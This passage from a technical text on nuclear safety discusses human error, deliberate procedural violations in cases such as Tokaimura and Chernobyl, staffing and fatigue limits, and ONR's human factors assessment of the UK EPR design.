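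The operator at Davis-Besse also made an error of commission, but one that was much easier to predict. He understood the situation but pressed the wrong buttons. An analyst could find that error by studying the panel, as the company's own analysts did. Finding the error at Three Mile Island would have required an analyst to imagine a leak at the top of the pressuriser, work out what the gauges would show and know what the crew had learned about them. Even then, the analyst would have had little data for estimating how often a crew would be misled.

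### Why event records cannot supply error rates

Plants report some errors but rarely record how many times staff did the same job correctly, so analysts can't calculate an error rate from the reports alone. To calculate human error rates for pumps and valves, Brookhaven National Laboratory had to estimate the number of opportunities for error from the experience of licensed senior operators.

The count of errors is also incomplete. Staff may correct a mistake at once and see no reason to report it, or they may fear the consequences of reporting it. Suppose a plant has three reported errors in an estimated 1,000 valve operations, which gives a rate of 0.003. If staff reported only one error in five, the true rate is 0.015. If the estimate of opportunities was also twice too high, the true rate is 0.03. The analyst cannot tell from the reports alone which figure is right. According to EPRI,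 most empirical research on human error in industry has relied only on such reports.

ONR's caution about relying on such records alone therefore also applies to choosing error probabilities. The records are more useful for showing how people fail. A licensee could learn from Davis-Besse that its operators should practise restarting a pump by hand, and that a vital control should not sit at knee height among four similar ones. But it could not estimate how often an operator would press the wrong button, because nobody counted the correct presses.

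## Deliberate departures from procedure

People sometimes know what a procedure requires and choose to do something else. In its guide on human reliability, ONR calls this a *violation*, meaning a deliberate but not malicious departure from a rule, procedure or standard. The definition excludes sabotage, which is malicious, and unintended errors, such as that of the operator at Davis-Besse who pressed the wrong buttons while trying to do what his training had taught him.

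People who break a rule rarely want the harm it is meant to prevent. A technician who signs for a valve check without doing it expects the valve to be open, and is usually right, so the habit can last for years.

Human factors specialists commonly distinguish three kinds of violation. *Routine* violations have become the normal way of working. For example, staff might fill in the daily tank-level sheet without visiting the gauge because the level never changes, and newcomers learn to do the same. *Situational* violations happen when circumstances make the rule hard to follow, such as when a job needs two people and only one is on shift. *Exceptional* violations are rare and often happen when someone is trying to solve an unusual problem.

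A case at Sellafield, a large nuclear site in north-west England, seems to have been exceptional. In December 2013, two managers trying to repair a contaminated thermometer removed it without authorisation from a storage tank for highly radioactive liquid, releasing contamination into an area not designed to contain it. According to ONR's *Cautions issued to Sellafield workers* (2014), they knew what the company's rules required. ONR gave them formal cautions, the first it had issued to individual employees.

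### What an error probability leaves out

Most methods for calculating human error probabilities (HEPs) estimate how often people fail while trying to follow the procedure. The probability of misreading a gauge, for example, applies only when someone looks at the gauge. HEART partly accounts for deliberate departures, because one of its error-producing conditions is an incentive to use a more dangerous procedure. But that condition can at most double the reservoir task's nominal HEP, from 0.003 to 0.006.

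The effect of violations could be much larger. Suppose a worker who checks a valve properly misses a closed one three times in a thousand, but signs for 5 per cent of checks without going to the valve. The probability of missing a closed valve is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.003 = 0.053

That is about 18 times the HEP. A clearer label on the valve would reduce the 0.003 but make almost no difference to the total.

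A second checker may not help much either. If the second worker has the same habits and the two act independently, the probability that both miss a closed valve is about 0.003. If both skip the check on the same busy days, it is about 0.05. These figures are made up, but they show why an analyst who has studied only errors may greatly overestimate how much a check helps.

### What ONR asks for

ONR expects the task analysis to cover reasonably foreseeable violations as well as errors. The analyst works out how someone might depart from the procedure, what would happen next, and how the plant or another person would reveal and correct the problem. The licensee needs evidence for any recovery it claims. Where the consequences could be serious, the analyst also considers whether a violation during the recovery could make the fault worse.

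For the tank-level sheet, the analyst might find that the gauge is at the top of a long staircase, that a skipped visit could leave a low level unnoticed for a day, and that an alarm would reveal the low level sooner. The analyst would then need to show that staff do not also ignore the alarm. In its guide on administrative controls, ONR expects regular audits to show that such controls keep working. These audits matter because routine violations may develop long after the licensee has written the safety case.

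The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 require suitable and sufficient risk assessments, and ONR says these must consider the risk of people acting outside their procedures and training. The courts also take the view that employers' duties extend beyond obvious risks, so a licensee cannot dismiss a dangerous shortcut just because the procedure forbids it.

It is harder to say which violations are foreseeable. In its investigation of the thermometer case, ONR (2014) described the two managers as experienced and well respected, and reported that they could give no rational explanation for what they did. It considered whether they had felt pressure to fix the thermometer, had too much work or lacked plant drawings, but found no evidence to establish any of these. ONR needed proof because it was deciding whether to take enforcement action. An analyst trying to prevent the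 next case needs less evidence, and could reasonably foresee that someone might be tempted to repair a faulty instrument on the spot.

### Tokaimura, 1999

At Tokaimura in Japan, the company JCO prepared uranium for a research reactor. If too much enriched uranium solution collects in a compact shape, a nuclear chain reaction can start. The licence therefore limited the conversion facility to 2.4 kg of uranium at the enrichment in use. In the approved process, the solution also passed through a column, shaped to prevent a chain reaction, before reaching a wider tank.

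The IAEA's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission Following the Accident* (1999) describes how JCO and its workers departed from that process. In November 1996, JCO changed its procedure without the regulator's permission to let workers dissolve the uranium in steel buckets. They did this several times before the accident. In September 1999, workers poured the solution from the buckets directly into the wide tank, which even the revised procedure did not allow.

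They poured in four batches on 29 September and three more the next morning. By then the tank held about 40 litres of solution containing about 16 kg of uranium, and a chain reaction began. It continued for about 20 hours. Three workers developed acute radiation sickness, and two of them died from it, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999*.

Sixteen kilograms in seven batches is about 2.3 kg each, so a single batch would have been just within the limit. By the end of the first day the tank held roughly 10 kg, more than four times the limit, and nothing had happened. Workers who judged the method by its results would have had no reason to stop.

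The case also shows that it can be hard to say who committed a violation. A worker who used a bucket was following JCO's written procedure, but that procedure departed from the process the regulator had approved. The workers departed from JCO's procedure when they used the wide tank, but they may not have understood the danger. The IAEA team found that JCO seemed to have no clear and specific training requirements. An analyst who calculated the chance of a slip in the approved process would have learned almost nothing about the risk of this accident.

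### The falsified measurements at Sellafield, 1999

British Nuclear Fuels Limited (BNFL) made mixed oxide fuel pellets at Sellafield, and staff measured the diameters of a sample by hand as a secondary check. In September 1999, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), whose inspectorate then regulated nuclear sites, began investigating after BNFL reported that some records appeared to be false (Nuclear Engineering International, *BNFL meets safety targets*). Workers had copied spreadsheets of measurements and changed the lot and batch numbers to make the copies look genuine, according to *The Misuse of Spreadsheets in the Nuclear Fuel Industry*.

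HSE blamed a "systematic management failure" for allowing this, in a part of its report quoted by Nuclear Engineering International. HSE could not establish a motive, but it pointed to the tedium of the work, the poor ergonomic design of the plant and the ease of manipulating the computer records. An analyst could have noticed all three conditions before the falsification began.

In an earlier case, from 1996, someone accidentally deleted a set of measurements that had already been confirmed as acceptable, and staff replaced them with data from the previous lot, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2000). Measuring the sample again would have been honest but slower.

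HSE was satisfied that the fuel would be safe to use, so *The Misuse of Spreadsheets* goes too far when it warns of uncontrolled nuclear reactions. The more lasting problem is that a licensee may cite years of completed checks to show that staff follow a procedure, but the records look the same whether staff did the checks or copied the results.

### Chernobyl, 1986

On 26 April 1986, operators at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing a turbine generator when the reactor's power surged and destroyed it. That August, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the accident resulted from an unlikely combination of rule violations by the staff. The IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) found this explanation plausible and relied on it in its first report, INSAG-1.

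Six years later, the group revised its account in INSAG-7, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). It found that several of the supposed violations had not broken any rules.

| Allegation in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Operators ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed, though it should have |
| They ran all eight main coolant pumps | No document forbade this, but the flow through some pumps broke limits |
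| They disabled the emergency cooling | The Chief Engineer had approved this, as the rules allowed; it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked the automatic shutdown that follows the loss of both turbines | Normal procedures required this at low power |
| They disabled the shutdown on low water level in the steam drums | They did not, though they failed to reset its level as a rule required |
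| They kept too little control rod capacity in the core | They did, and this was more dangerous than INSAG had realised |

The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core. The operators probably knew that the number was falling, but INSAG thought they probably did not know its value during the critical part of the test. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation and had become unreliable. Operators also thought the limit was meant to help them keep the power evenly distributed. They did not know that with too few rods in the core, extra steam would increase the power sharply.

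The rods also had a design fault. A length of graphite hung below each one, with water beneath it. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite displaced water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, and this could briefly increase the power at the bottom of the core. Inserting the rods to shut the reactor down was probably a decisive step in destroying it. Engineers had found the fault at another plant in 1983, but the designers did not correct it, and the Soviet experts did not mention it in Vienna.

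INSAG did not clear the operators. When they could not reach the 700 megawatts the test plan called for, they went ahead at 200 without approval, knowing that the reactor was not in the required condition. This was clearly a violation. By ONR's definition, running with too few rods may have been at least partly an error, since the operators could not have deliberately crossed the limit if they did not know where they were in relation to it.

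Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, later argued in Nuclear Engineering International that INSAG was still wrong about how the coolant had behaved. He had an obvious interest in defending the operators, just as the Soviet authorities had an interest in blaming them. Analysts who use accident reports to study violations should therefore check which rules existed at the time and who wrote the first account.

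### How often people set procedures aside

These cases show that violations can continue for years, but they do not give a violation rate. At Tokaimura, for example, the IAEA reported that workers had used the buckets "several times", but did not say how many batches they had prepared by the approved method.

Investigators may also find that staff did not follow a procedure but not establish why. At Sellafield's Thorp reprocessing plant, a leak went undetected for about eight months before April 2005. The operating company pleaded guilty to long-running licence breaches and was fined £500,000, according to World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*. Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed* gives a failure to follow key operating instructions as one reason the leak went undetected, but that finding alone does not show whether staff forgot the instructions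 or ignored them.

Surveys and observation face the same difficulty as task analysis, because staff may hide skipped steps or take more care while someone is watching.

Electronic records may be more useful. In the thermometer case, ONR used access records and personal radiation monitors to confirm that the two managers had been involved. A licensee could compare similar records with signed check sheets. If all 300 signed checks in a random sample matched a visit to the right room, the licensee could be 95 per cent confident that staff skipped fewer than 1 per cent of visits, but it still would not know whether they had looked at the gauge.

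### The case for departing from procedure

Some safety researchers, particularly in resilience engineering, object to treating every departure as a threat. Procedures cannot cover every situation, and people keep complex plants running partly by adjusting to conditions the writers did not foresee. On this view, a plant might be less safe if everyone followed every instruction literally.

For example, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse avoided a long clean-up by holding off bleed and feed when the procedure called for it. Chernobyl also partly supports the argument, because the rules allowed or even required some of the operators' dangerous actions.

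A good adaptation and a dangerous shortcut can look the same to the person departing from procedure. If the pumps at Davis-Besse had not restarted, the supervisor's delay would have used up time that the crew needed. The method that the workers at Tokaimura had found also seemed to work until the seventh batch.

INSAG argues that when a test cannot go as planned, staff should stop and put any change through a review process arranged in advance. This is sound advice for tests and maintenance, where stopping is usually safe, but a crew may not be able to stop during an accident. The licensee can give the crew some discretion in the emergency procedures and train people to use it. The argument for adaptation therefore supports flexible procedures more than secret departures from them, which a safety case cannot rely on, even when they are improvements, because managers do not know about them.

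### What the safety case can do

One response is to remove the reason for the violation. If a check is tedious, the licensee could have the measuring instrument send its readings directly to a record that staff cannot edit, which would save effort and make falsification harder. If a procedure is impractical, the people who use it need a quick way to get it changed, and ONR expects licensees to provide one.

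Punishment may deter some people, as ONR intended in the thermometer case, but it may also lead others to hide what they do, which could make routine violations harder to find.

Engineers can also make a violation harmless or more difficult. At Tokaimura, a tank with a safe shape like the approved column's might have prevented the chain reaction no matter how many buckets the workers emptied into it. At Chernobyl, operators could disable some safety systems by connecting wires to accessible terminals. After the accident, according to INSAG, Soviet plants of the same type began requiring two keys to bypass the emergency protection. This stops one person from acting alone, but it is a weak barrier if both keyholders want to finish the same test.

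If neither approach is enough, the licensee has to claim less for the human action. Suppose audits of the valve check support only 95 per cent compliance. The licensee should then assume that the check fails at least one time in 20, even if the HEP for a careful worker is 0.003. If the plant needs a failure probability of 0.001, equipment will have to provide most of the protection.

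## Staffing, workload and fatigue

A human error probability applies to someone who is present and awake. If one shift in 50 is a person short, and the crew cannot do the job without that person, the action fails at least once in 50 demands, however good the procedure is. A licensee that credits an action therefore has to show that enough competent, alert people will be there at any hour.

Under ONR's 2014 principles, the licensee uses task analysis to work out how many people it needs (EHF.11, on staffing). It also controls fatigue and manages the effects of stress, alcohol and drugs (EHF.12, on fitness for duty). It has to analyse the workload of claimed actions and demonstrate that people can reasonably manage it (paragraph 452). Where practicable, it does this during inactive commissioning, when staff test the plant before any radioactive material arrives. ONR's *Staffing Levels and Task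 Organisation* (TAG 061, 2023) helps inspectors apply all three provisions.

### Three people or two

In a hypothetical example, an alarm shows that a cooling tank is draining. The supervisor needs ten minutes to diagnose the fault. Two people must then turn valves in separate rooms at the same time, because opening either valve alone would drain the tank faster. Each valve is eight minutes' walk from the control room and takes ten minutes to turn, and both must be open by minute 35. Someone must also finish a ten-minute emergency call from the control room by minute 25. The times are best estimates, as in a probabilistic safety analysis, so the thirty-minute rule adds no wait.

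| Minutes | Supervisor | Field operator 1 | Field operator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Diagnoses the fault | Free | Free |
| 10–18 | Makes the emergency call | Walks to the first valve | Walks to the second valve |
| 18–20 | Finishes the call | Turns the valve | Turns the valve |
| 20–28 | Watches the displays | Finishes turning | Finishes turning |

Three people meet both deadlines, with five minutes to spare for the call and seven for the valves. If field operator 2 is missing, the supervisor has to turn a valve too, and the crew must choose which job to do first.

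| Order of work with two people | Call finished (deadline 25) | Valves open (deadline 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Call, then valves | 20 | 38 |
| Valves, then call | 46 | 28 |

Both people could miss a deadline even if they made no mistakes. The designer could automate the call, but then the control room would be empty for 26 minutes while both walked to the valves, turned them and came back.

Three is therefore the *minimum staff complement* for this fault, the number of qualified people who must always be present. ONR expects the licensee to set the minimum from the scenario that needs the most people and effort, which may not be the most dangerous one. A lesser fault without a clear procedure can require more decisions than a serious one with a well-practised response. The count also has to cover everyone involved, so if field operator 2 belongs to the fire team, a fire that damages the tank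 will need a fourth person.

### From a staffing concept to a rota

Early in a design, the licensee forms a staffing concept, a rough idea of how many people the plant needs and what skills they should have. Licensees often start from similar plants, but ONR wants them to account for any differences between those plants and the new one.

ONR cites some evidence that computerised interfaces in control rooms "do not necessarily reduce staffing needs", and expects the licensee to justify any staffing reduction it assumes. The two studies it cites date from 2000 and 2001, so they are weak evidence about current displays. ONR is still right to put the burden of proof on the licensee, because a screen cannot turn the second valve in the example.

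Task analysis later turns the concept into staff numbers, and the licensee then needs enough employees to fill every shift. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) warns that it is not enough for every role to be "covered" on paper. The licensee has to allow for leave, sickness and training. Keeping three people on duty around the clock takes 504 hours of work a week. If each employee is contracted for 36 hours a week and is available for 80 per cent of them, the licensee needs 18 employees to fill the three places.

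Before the plant operates, the licensee tests whether the minimum crew can carry out the procedures in time and keep track of the plant's condition. Once the plant is running, it watches for signs of strain, such as heavy overtime, maintenance backlogs, rising sick leave and shifts staffed below the minimum. Licence condition 36 requires the licensee to control any staffing change that may affect safety, and ONR can order it to halt such a change.

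### Measuring workload

The simplest measure is *timeline occupancy*, the share of the available time that people spend working. The jobs in the example add up to 56 minutes of work. Three people have 105 minutes between them before the valve deadline, so their average occupancy is 53 per cent. For two people it is 80 per cent.

Both crews fall within the 50 to 80 per cent occupancy that some analysts treat as acceptable, but ONR says such ranges have no empirical basis. Here the average does not show that three jobs overlap. Occupancy also counts ten minutes of difficult diagnosis the same as ten minutes of turning a valve.

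Rating scales capture some of that difference. The Energy Institute's *Workload and staffing levels* (2016) describes three. In NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate a task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, and can also weight these six scales by importance. In SWAT, they rate time pressure, mental effort and stress on three levels each. In instantaneous self-assessment, they rate how busy they are on a five-point scale at regular intervals, such as every five minutes.

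Operators' ratings of their own workload can obscure a short peak if collected after the task, but collecting them during the task interrupts the work. Operators may also feel comfortable because they have missed a problem. The Three Mile Island crew, for example, did not know about the leak, so they would not have rated themselves as overloaded by it.

Physiological measures, such as heart rate, do not rely on a person's opinion, but they are hard to interpret because a racing heart could come from a hard decision, fear or climbing stairs. The Energy Institute discusses these measures mainly for physical work and expects companies to use them only in special cases.

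An operator with a low score on any of these measures may still miss things. The psychologist Norman Mackworth showed this in the 1940s by having people watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and report an occasional double step. The task was very easy, but they missed more double steps after the first half-hour. The Energy Institute says that operators with too little to do may also look for other ways to occupy themselves. ONR suggests that a reasonable occupancy for a task requiring constant vigilance might be below 50 per cent. But cutting the workload further will not help someone who misses things because so little happens.

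### What fatigue does to an error probability

The most direct figure for safety cases comes from a 2001 paper by NRC staff, which ONR quotes. Studies from many industries suggested that working more than 12 hours in a shift can more than double or triple error probabilities. An HEP of 0.01 would rise above 0.02 or 0.03.

Time awake matters as well as time at work. In a 1997 experiment, Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid tested 40 people on a hand-eye tracking task, once during 28 hours awake and once while drinking alcohol. After 17 hours awake, they performed about as badly as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 per cent. After 24 hours, their performance matched a level of about 0.10 per cent, which is over the English drink-driving limit. An operator who gets up at seven in the morning and starts a first night shift at seven that evening has been awake for 17 hours at midnight and 24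 at the end of the shift. The task was much simpler than diagnosing a plant fault, so the comparison with alcohol may not carry over exactly.

In 2003, Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker pooled studies of industrial accidents and injuries. The risk was about 30 per cent higher on night shifts than on morning shifts, and about 36 per cent higher on the fourth consecutive night than on the first. The studies measured accidents and injuries, not control room errors, and the work done at night may differ from the work done by day.

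The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and the 1985 event at Davis-Besse all began between one and four in the morning. Fatigue may have contributed, but three well-known events are far too few to show that it caused any of them.

If fatigue doubles or triples an error probability, the change is smaller than the uncertainty in many such probabilities. Fatigue matters more when a safety case relies on several people, because it can affect the whole shift and so make their errors indirectly dependent. If three otherwise independent checkers each become three times as likely to miss a closed valve, the chance that all three miss it rises by a factor of 27.

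Based on evidence of this kind, ONR advises its inspectors that scheduled shifts should not exceed 12 hours, including handover, and that staff should have 11 hours off between shifts. Studies suggest a limit of three night shifts in a row, with perhaps 48 hours off after two or more. Where practicable, managers should avoid scheduling safety-critical work between two and six in the morning. This helps with maintenance and testing, the source of many Type A errors, but faults can still occur during those hours.

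### Peach Bottom and the American limits

On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant did not restart until 1989. No accident had occurred, so a count of failed operator actions would not have revealed the problem. But any claim that an operator would respond promptly to a quiet change on a display was false while the operator was asleep.

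In 2008 the NRC issued a final rule that added enforceable fatigue requirements to its existing rules on drugs and alcohol (*NRC Updates 'Fitness of Duty' Requirements*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2008). The regulation, 10 CFR Part 26, limits operators and other key staff to 16 hours' work in any 24 hours, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days, and requires minimum breaks and days off.

Someone could comply with these outer limits and still be very tired, but the limits do exclude the worst cases. Before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, some operators had worked 12 hours a day for 30 days, or 84 hours a week, according to evidence that the Energy Institute reproduces. On the day of the explosion, one person was running the controls of three process units.

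The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), proposed in June 2026, would change Part 26. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the ordinary hour limits would remain, but a plant could use other fatigue controls for up to 60 days if outside conditions forced staff to stay on site. Assessors could also judge a worker's fatigue by video, with a trained person in the room to notice what the camera might miss. As of early October 2026, the NRC had not finalized the proposal, so the existing limits still applied.

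The exception would relax the limits when replacements cannot reach the plant, which is also when staff are likely to be most tired. A licensee may have no better choice, since sending people home would leave too few on site, but it should then claim less credit in its safety case for the actions of those staff.

### NuScale's three operators

The American company NuScale designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors and one control room. NRC rules would have required a licensed operator at the controls of each fuelled reactor, and the NRC's staffing table did not cover more than two reactors run from one room. NuScale proposed six operators for all 12.

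NuScale tested the idea in August 2016. Two crews each worked through three demanding simulator scenarios, and the NRC audited one of the two weeks of trials, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC accepted six operators. NuScale then asked to reduce this to three and remove the *shift technical advisor*, an engineer the NRC had required on every shift after Three Mile Island to give the crew independent advice.

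NuScale Power's *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan* (2021) includes the NRC's evaluation of this second request. Crews of three faced three new scenarios on a 12-reactor simulator. One involved reactor core damage that the crew could not prevent, and another affected all the reactors at once. The crews completed every task that had a time limit. In one trial, the crew left an administrative task unfinished because they had sensibly turned to a more urgent problem.

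Average NASA-TLX scores by position ranged from 10 to 28 out of 100. A supervisor gave the highest single score, 80, for frustration in the core damage scenario. Operators scored between 90 and 100 per cent on tests of how well they understood the plant's condition. In May 2021 the NRC accepted the three-person crew, without the advisor.

The trials alone would be weak evidence for this decision. If two crews each ran three scenarios, six successes would show only that the failure rate was below about 39 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The scenarios were also deliberately busy, so the low workload scores do not show whether three people would stay alert through a quiet night. All three operators began each trial in the control room, although the plan allows one to be elsewhere on site.

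The plant's design provides much stronger support. The NRC accepted the plan on condition that the safety case credits no operator action in design basis events. The risk analysis may include only a few important actions, such as the two in the original design, and one person must be able to recognise easily when they are needed and carry them out from the control room. Because the safety case relies so little on the crew, a missing third operator should make little difference at NuScale's plant, whereas the claim in the valve example fails if a person is missing.

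The case for removing the advisor is less clear. The NRC reasoned that better displays replace part of the advisor's job and that the second senior operator on the shift can give advice. But that operator is part of the crew and sees the same displays, so their advice is less independent than the advisor's. At Three Mile Island, someone who had just arrived from outside suggested closing the second valve.

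In May 2025, the NRC approved a later NuScale design, the US460 (NRC's *Standard Design Approval for the NuScale Power Company, LLC US460 Power Plant* (2025)). Its human factors design was not yet complete, but the NRC judged the design process acceptable. To use the three-person plan, any plant still has to meet the plan's conditions.

### Reactors with nobody on site

Developers of microreactors, which are much smaller still, want to run some of them remotely. In March 2026, the NRC announced its final Part 53 rule, a licensing route for reactors of any type (Nuclear Engineering International). *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*, a summary by the policy-tracking service PRIA, lists reduced staffing and remote operation among the approaches the rule allows.

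A few weeks later, the NRC proposed Part 57, a separate licensing route for microreactors. According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026), an applicant would have to show that an accident would expose someone at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts). The NRC also asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation, so its position may change before the rule is final.

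Some of these plants could also design their own fitness-for-duty programmes. Pillsbury reports that a licensee would first have to show either that the reactor needs no operator action to stay within the 1 rem limit, or that no credible operator or maintenance error could make it exceed the limit. The first test alone could miss a Type A error, such as a valve left closed after maintenance. If one tired technician services 20 identical reactors, a single misunderstanding could affect them all.

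ONR's staffing guide has no separate rules for an unattended reactor, but its usual questions about time and staff numbers still apply. If the two valves in the example were at an unstaffed remote site, a licensee could credit the action only if two people could get there and open both before the tank ran dry.

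## Human factors in UK reactor design assessments

When a company submits a new reactor design for Generic Design Assessment (GDA) in Britain, nobody has yet hired the operators, written their procedures or planned their shifts. The regulators still have to judge whether people will be able to do the tasks the design requires. ONR's published reports show how its inspectors apply the principles to real designs.

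### Building people into the design

EHF.1 calls for a systematic approach to *human factors integration* throughout a facility's life. This means designers take account of people's abilities and limits while they can still change the design. ONR's *Human Factors Integration (HFI)* (TAG 058, 2023) explains what inspectors should look for.

The first thing is a plan that sets out which analyses the project needs, how detailed they should be, when they are due and which standards apply.

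The plan needs qualified people to carry it out. ONR generally expects the lead human factors specialist to have as much authority as the leads in other technical disciplines. It also wants specialists in the design team, because those who work only on the safety case are likely to have little influence on the design. A licensee may hire contractors, but it must know enough to question their work. Human factors specialists are scarce in the UK, and some licensees use contractors even to supervise this work.

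The project also keeps a register of assumptions and unresolved issues, so that if an architect moves a staircase and lengthens an operator's walk to a valve, someone rechecks the safety claim. ONR warns against leaving project managers to close these entries alone, since they may not see what an issue means for safety. If the project closes an issue without fully solving it, the safety case has to address the remaining weakness.

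The evidence should become more detailed as the design develops. At the concept stage, the designer describes how people will run the plant in normal operation and in accidents, and describes the future staff, including their body sizes. During detailed design, specialists check rooms, displays and alarms against those descriptions. ONR cautions that computer models often use human figures of one standard size, so a figure pictured beside a pump may not show whether a larger worker could reach it. Later checks and trials, up to commissioning, test whether the finished design works for the people using it.

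### The UK EPR

EDF and AREVA submitted the UK EPR, a pressurised water reactor based on Flamanville 3 in France, for GDA. At the time, GDA had four steps, which covered preparation, claims, arguments and detailed evidence in turn. ONR did no human factors work in Step 2 and started partway through Step 3, so most of its human factors assessment took place in Step 4.

ONR's *Step 4 Human Factors Assessment of the EDF and AREVA UK EPR* (2011) divides the work into five streams:

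- whether evidence supported the operator actions in the safety case;
- whether the methods for calculating human error probabilities (HEPs) were suitable;
- whether staff could maintain the equipment reliably;
- how well the companies had integrated human factors into the project;
- whether the control rooms, working conditions, displays, procedures and division of work met modern standards across the plant.

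ONR and the companies agreed to leave staffing, training and the final procedures until a licensee could decide them, but the risk analysis needed assumptions about them in the meantime. EDF and AREVA's human error probabilities (HEPs) therefore depended on the assumption that the procedures, which had not yet been written, "will be well written and complete", and that the training would be too.

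### Four analyses for about 250 actions

The probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) included nearly 190 Type A errors, fewer than ten Type B errors and 59 Type C errors. The Type A errors covered only manual valves left in the wrong position. EDF and AREVA assumed that equipment failure rates already included other maintenance and calibration errors. They had not modelled harmful actions a crew might take after misdiagnosing a fault.

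The inspector would normally have examined 36 of these roughly 250 actions. A random sample of that size gives 99 per cent confidence that the share of well-supported claims in the sample is within 20 percentage points of the share in the whole safety case.

EDF and AREVA had no task analyses of the kind ONR expected, partly because French regulators approached human factors differently. During Step 4, they had four such analyses prepared. Under the same formula, a random sample of four would have a margin of error of plus or minus 64 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful. The inspector drew no firm conclusions about the other actions.

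The inspector considered the analyses, written by experienced specialists, rigorous and generally of very high quality. However, they only partly substantiated three of the four tasks and did not substantiate the fourth.

| Task | Claimed HEP | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Start the backup diesel generators within two hours of losing outside power | 0.0021 | The analysts had not covered the crew's workload, communication or possible misdiagnosis |
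| Start cooling the reactor down within 30 minutes of a small leak | 0.043 | The task would take at least 38 minutes |
| Connect or refill the emergency feedwater tanks within six hours | 0.0001 | The analysts had not considered automation, or whether an external hazard could block access |
| Maintain the pumps that inject boron | None given | The analysts had studied the pumps separately from other work and nearby systems |

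Accidents in which the crew failed at the cooldown task made up 12.8 per cent of the calculated frequency of core damage. If the crew always failed at it, core damage would be 3.9 times as frequent. The 30 minutes allowed for cooldown is a deadline, unlike the compulsory wait in the thirty-minute rule, so a crew that needs 38 minutes will fail every time rather than 4.3 per cent of the time.

ONR's specialists thought the accident model was too pessimistic and expected that EDF and AREVA could support the claim once they revised the model, perhaps with changes to displays or procedures. That may be right, but the problem was not apparent from the original HEP.

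The feedwater claim had the opposite weakness, because crews had plenty of time but the HEP was very low. EDF and AREVA defended 0.0001 as reasonable given the six hours available and the help an emergency team could provide. They also calculated that an HEP ten times higher, 0.001, would raise the core damage frequency by 32 per cent. Frazer-Nash later thought 0.001 was the lowest HEP that licensees could generally claim for tasks involving a computer interface.

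Operators would have to work in four areas of the plant to connect the tanks, and someone in the control room would have to watch the water level for a long time. The inspector wanted the companies to consider controlling the level automatically. Failing that, they could add controls in the main control room so that nobody had to go to the valves.

### Actions inside thirty minutes

EDF and AREVA stated that nobody would need to act in the control room for at least 30 minutes after a significant event, or elsewhere on the plant for at least 60 minutes. The inspector found no arguments or evidence for this claim in the companies' 2009 safety report.

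The PSA did include earlier actions, which a best-estimate analysis is allowed to do. After a small leak, for example, the crew might start a partial cooldown within 15 minutes and bleed and feed within 30. EDF and AREVA tested the effect of assuming that failure at one operator action guaranteed failure at the next. The calculated core damage frequency rose by 41 per cent, mainly because of these two actions. A licensee could therefore meet the thirty-minute rule in its design basis analysis while its overall risk figure still depended noticeably on quick operator action.

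### When a computer chooses the procedure

After Three Mile Island, EDF developed emergency procedures that do not require operators to identify the fault. Operators monitor a few vital conditions, such as whether the reactor has enough cooling, and follow the procedure for the plant's current state. The UK EPR adds an automatic diagnosis system that shows the crew which procedure to start with and when to switch.

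EDF and AREVA argued that this largely removed the risk of misdiagnosis. The inspector agreed that crews would no longer need to identify the specific fault, but pointed out that they would still have to work out the plant's condition when choosing actions within a procedure. If the automatic system failed, they would also have to choose the procedure themselves. The companies had not provided enough evidence that crews could do this.

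A safety engineer was to provide an independent check by watching the plant from a separate conventional panel, using different indications and a paper procedure. This check is more independent than having a second person read the same screen.

But the whole crew would have to use the backup panel if the main computer system failed. Normally, one operator chooses the strategy and another carries it out. The designers had laid out the backup panel in the traditional way, by part of the plant, so both operators might need to move around all of it. They could therefore lose automatic diagnosis and their usual way of working together at the same time.

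The inspector also doubted that error rates from THERP, on which the companies' methods relied, suited a control room run largely through computer screens.

EDF and AREVA argued that simple, well-designed equipment would reduce violations by giving staff less reason to take shortcuts. The inspector replied that good design helps only if designers deliberately look for what tempts people to break rules. The studies of existing plants that the companies had supplied by then mainly covered operating performance and radiation doses.

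### One human factors engineer

ONR understood that the UK EPR project had only one dedicated human factors engineer, which the inspector called "clearly insufficient". The Flamanville 3 team had a coordinator, two full-time engineers and one part-time engineer. Other design engineers took a three-day course, which the inspector thought would at best make them aware of the subject.

Much of the specialist work had gone into the main control room. Requirements for the rest of the plant were often so general that two suppliers could meet them and still deliver equipment with incompatible markings and controls. EDF and AREVA had also defined future users as existing French operators, without giving detailed body measurements or considering how the workforce might change.

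The companies did better at learning from existing plants. Between 1996 and 1999, they studied how people worked with computerised controls, largely by watching crews at the Chooz B plant in France. They also tested the new control room's screens in simulator trials.

The trials mostly followed good practice, but the inspector found that the documents did not explain how the researchers would analyse the data. The inspector also found no evidence of a single register for problems found during the trials. The researchers measured workload with instantaneous self-assessment, a five-point rating scale, without showing that it was valid outside air traffic control.

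### Why the design could proceed

The inspector concluded that EDF and AREVA had not presented an adequate human factors safety case. ONR made this a *GDA Issue*, which the companies had to resolve before safety-related construction of the reactor buildings could begin. It also left at least 26 *assessment findings* for a future licensee to address as the project developed. Among other things, the licensee would have to list all Type B and Type C errors, record and support every assumption, and employ enough specialists.

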